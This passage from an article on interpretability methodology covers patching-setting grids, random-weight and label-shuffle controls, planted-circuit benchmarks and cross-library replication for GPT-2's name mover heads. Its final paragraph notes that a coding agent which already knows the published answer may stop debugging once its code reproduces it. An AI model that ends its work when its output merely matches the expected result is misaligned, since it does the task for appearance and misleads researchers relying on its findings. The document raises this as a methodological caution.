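For the six choices in a circuit test, Miller and colleagues list four levels of detail, three kinds of component, four replacement values and two options for each of the remaining three choices. That makes 384 combinations, not counting choices about the start token. Many of these combinations answer different questions. For example, destroying a head's output on a clean prompt tests whether the model needs the head, while restoring the output on a corrupted prompt tests whether the head is enough to bring the answer back. A head can pass one test and fail the other, so the two belong in separate analyses. The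 lab can also drop settings for good reason if it does so before seeing the results.

Jeong's study shows how much more the settings can matter than the library. In a method that reads emotions from text the model generates, Jeong varied eight choices, including the number of prompts, the layer, the token position and the chat template. The resulting emotion geometries had a correlation of only 0.02 to 0.03 in both Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. With the eight choices held fixed, changing the precision from 8-bit integers to 16-bit numbers gave correlations of only 0.215 and 0.527 in the two models. This is one author's preprint, and the combined figure doesn't show which of the eight choices lowered the correlation, though a grid of runs would.

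For the name mover, five choices with two options each make 32 runs, which take little time on a small model. The choices could be the start token, the replacement value, the metric, the order of the names, and whether to keep prompts that the model gets wrong. The last choice affects a lot of data, since GPT-2 Small answered only 79.7% of the prompts correctly in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026). If the effect is clear in 30 runs and weak in two, the claim holds with a stated exception. If the effect is near zero in half of the runs, it is probably a product of the lab's settings.

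A head can be important even if the drop is small. *Interpretability in the Wild* also describes backup heads that take over when the regular name movers are knocked out. The grid should therefore include the head's attention and its direct contribution to the logits, which don't depend on what later heads do. The sign also matters, because some heads make the right name less likely. Even if all 32 runs agree, they don't count as 32 replications, because they use one model, one library and mostly the same prompts.

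### Run the method where the answer is known

The simplest control is to replace the model's weights with random numbers. One of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads will always have the largest effect, so the researcher needs to know how large that top effect is in an untrained model. Heap and colleagues used the same control on labels for SAE latents, with troubling results. The researcher should compare effects in logits, because the usual patching score divides by the difference between the clean and corrupted runs. That difference is close to zero in a random model, which can make a meaningless effect look very large.

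The lab can shuffle the labels by choosing at random, for each prompt, which of the two names counts as correct. This removes the relationship under study but leaves the trained model unchanged. A head that adds 2 to the logit difference in favor of the correct name on each of 100 prompts will now add 2 on about half of them and subtract 2 on the rest. Its average should fall within 0.4 of zero in about 95% of shuffles. If the average stays near 2, the code probably isn't using the shuffled labels. Because the lab picked its head from 144, it should record the largest average among all the heads in each shuffle and check how often that reaches 2.

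To show that a method can find a real circuit, which neither control does, a lab needs a model with a planted circuit. Gupta and colleagues planted circuits by training small transformers to imitate known programs. They replaced a value inside the program with its value on another input, did the same to the matching part of the network, and trained until the two outputs agreed. They also penalised the network whenever intervening on any other part changed its output. Their 16 main models scored 100% on tests of both properties with held-out data.

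One of the other models performs a simplified version of the John-and-Mary task. It has six layers of four heads each and works in three steps: detecting the duplicate, suppressing it and moving the name. If the lab's code reports the name mover one layer too late, the code probably has a mix-up between the stream entering a layer and the stream leaving it. The lab can't use this model to check whether the code picks the right head, because each step corresponds to an entire layer. Most of the other models would be better for that check, because they match each of the program's heads to a single head.

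Testing on circuits that are known in advance can reveal differences between methods. ACDC and subnetwork probing had scored about the same on circuits found by people, but ACDC was clearly better on the planted circuits (*p* ≈ 0.0004). ACDC was not the best method on every model, however, and it could not be distinguished from edge attribution patching with integrated gradients. Plain edge attribution patching did badly, possibly because training to 100% accuracy had left the models with very small gradients.

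A method that relies on gradients might fail only because of how Gupta and colleagues trained these networks. That possibility weakens their argument that the benchmark is a worst case and that methods which fail on it won't give faithful results on state-of-the-art models. The planted answer also depends on the intervention. When values were replaced with their means, only the circuit's components affected the output, but when they were replaced with zeros, other components did too.

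### Repeat the result in different code

In the last step, the lab would rewrite the central measurement for another library. In nnsight, the outputs of GPT-2's heads are in one list of 768 numbers at the input to the attention output matrix, and head 9's output is numbers 576 to 639, counting from zero. The lab would replace those 64 numbers and measure the logit difference again. If replacing numbers 512 to 575 produced the effect instead, the effect would belong to head 8, and one of the two scripts would have an indexing mistake.

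When two libraries disagree, a researcher can usually find the fault by removing one layer of software at a time. Dumas asks anyone reporting a bug in nnterp to try the same thing in plain nnsight and to check that the model loads in Transformers. Some developers also compare libraries. *TDHook* (2025) reproduces the introductory examples from other libraries' documentation, mainly to compare speed and memory use, but it also checks that the results are consistent.

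How much agreement is worth now depends on the version of TransformerLens.

| | Old TransformerLens loader and nnsight | Bridge and nnsight |
|---|---|---|
| Published weights and settings | Shared | Shared |
| Tokenizer | Shared | Shared |
| Code for the model's layers | Separate | Shared, from Hugging Face |
| Hooks and names | Separate | Separate |
| PyTorch | Shared | Shared |

Before version 3.0, a match between the two libraries meant that two separately written transformers had computed the same thing. With the bridge, both libraries run Hugging Face's code, so a match tests only the hooks and the researcher's own scripts. If the layers are wrong, as they were when an error in Gemma 2's attention window lowered the model's MMLU score by 13 points, both libraries will reproduce the error exactly. Jeong's cosine of 0.999998 would be evidence that two implementations agree if it came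 from the old loader, but if it came from the bridge, it would mostly show that two sets of hooks read from the same place.

The change still left most users better off. The old loader's separate code caused many of the documented faults, and everyone who used it was exposed to them, but only people who also ran a second library benefited from its independence. Separate code would have been most useful for new models, because Hugging Face's code for them is more likely to contain a mistake than its code for GPT-2, but TransformerLens was slow to support new models. Separate code also did not help with errors in the published settings, such as the attention scale for Gemma 2 9B.

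For now, users can have both the old loader and the bridge. The second and third phases of the verification suite depend on the old loader, so they will lose their reference if Larson removes it as planned and the developers don't keep a copy for testing. The suite will then be able to compare the bridge only with Hugging Face's model, and both run the same layers.

A lab that needs a separate check after that must look outside these libraries. vLLM and llama.cpp have their own code for many models, and comparing output probabilities with either would test Hugging Face's layers. GPT-2 is simple enough that a researcher can write the whole forward pass in a page or two, load OpenAI's weights and test head 9 in that code.

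A coding agent could write that page, but it should not also decide whether the head moves names. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) shows GPT-5 listing heads 6 and 9 in layer 9 as the main name movers when asked about this circuit. An agent that already knows the published answer may stop debugging as soon as its code reproduces that answer.
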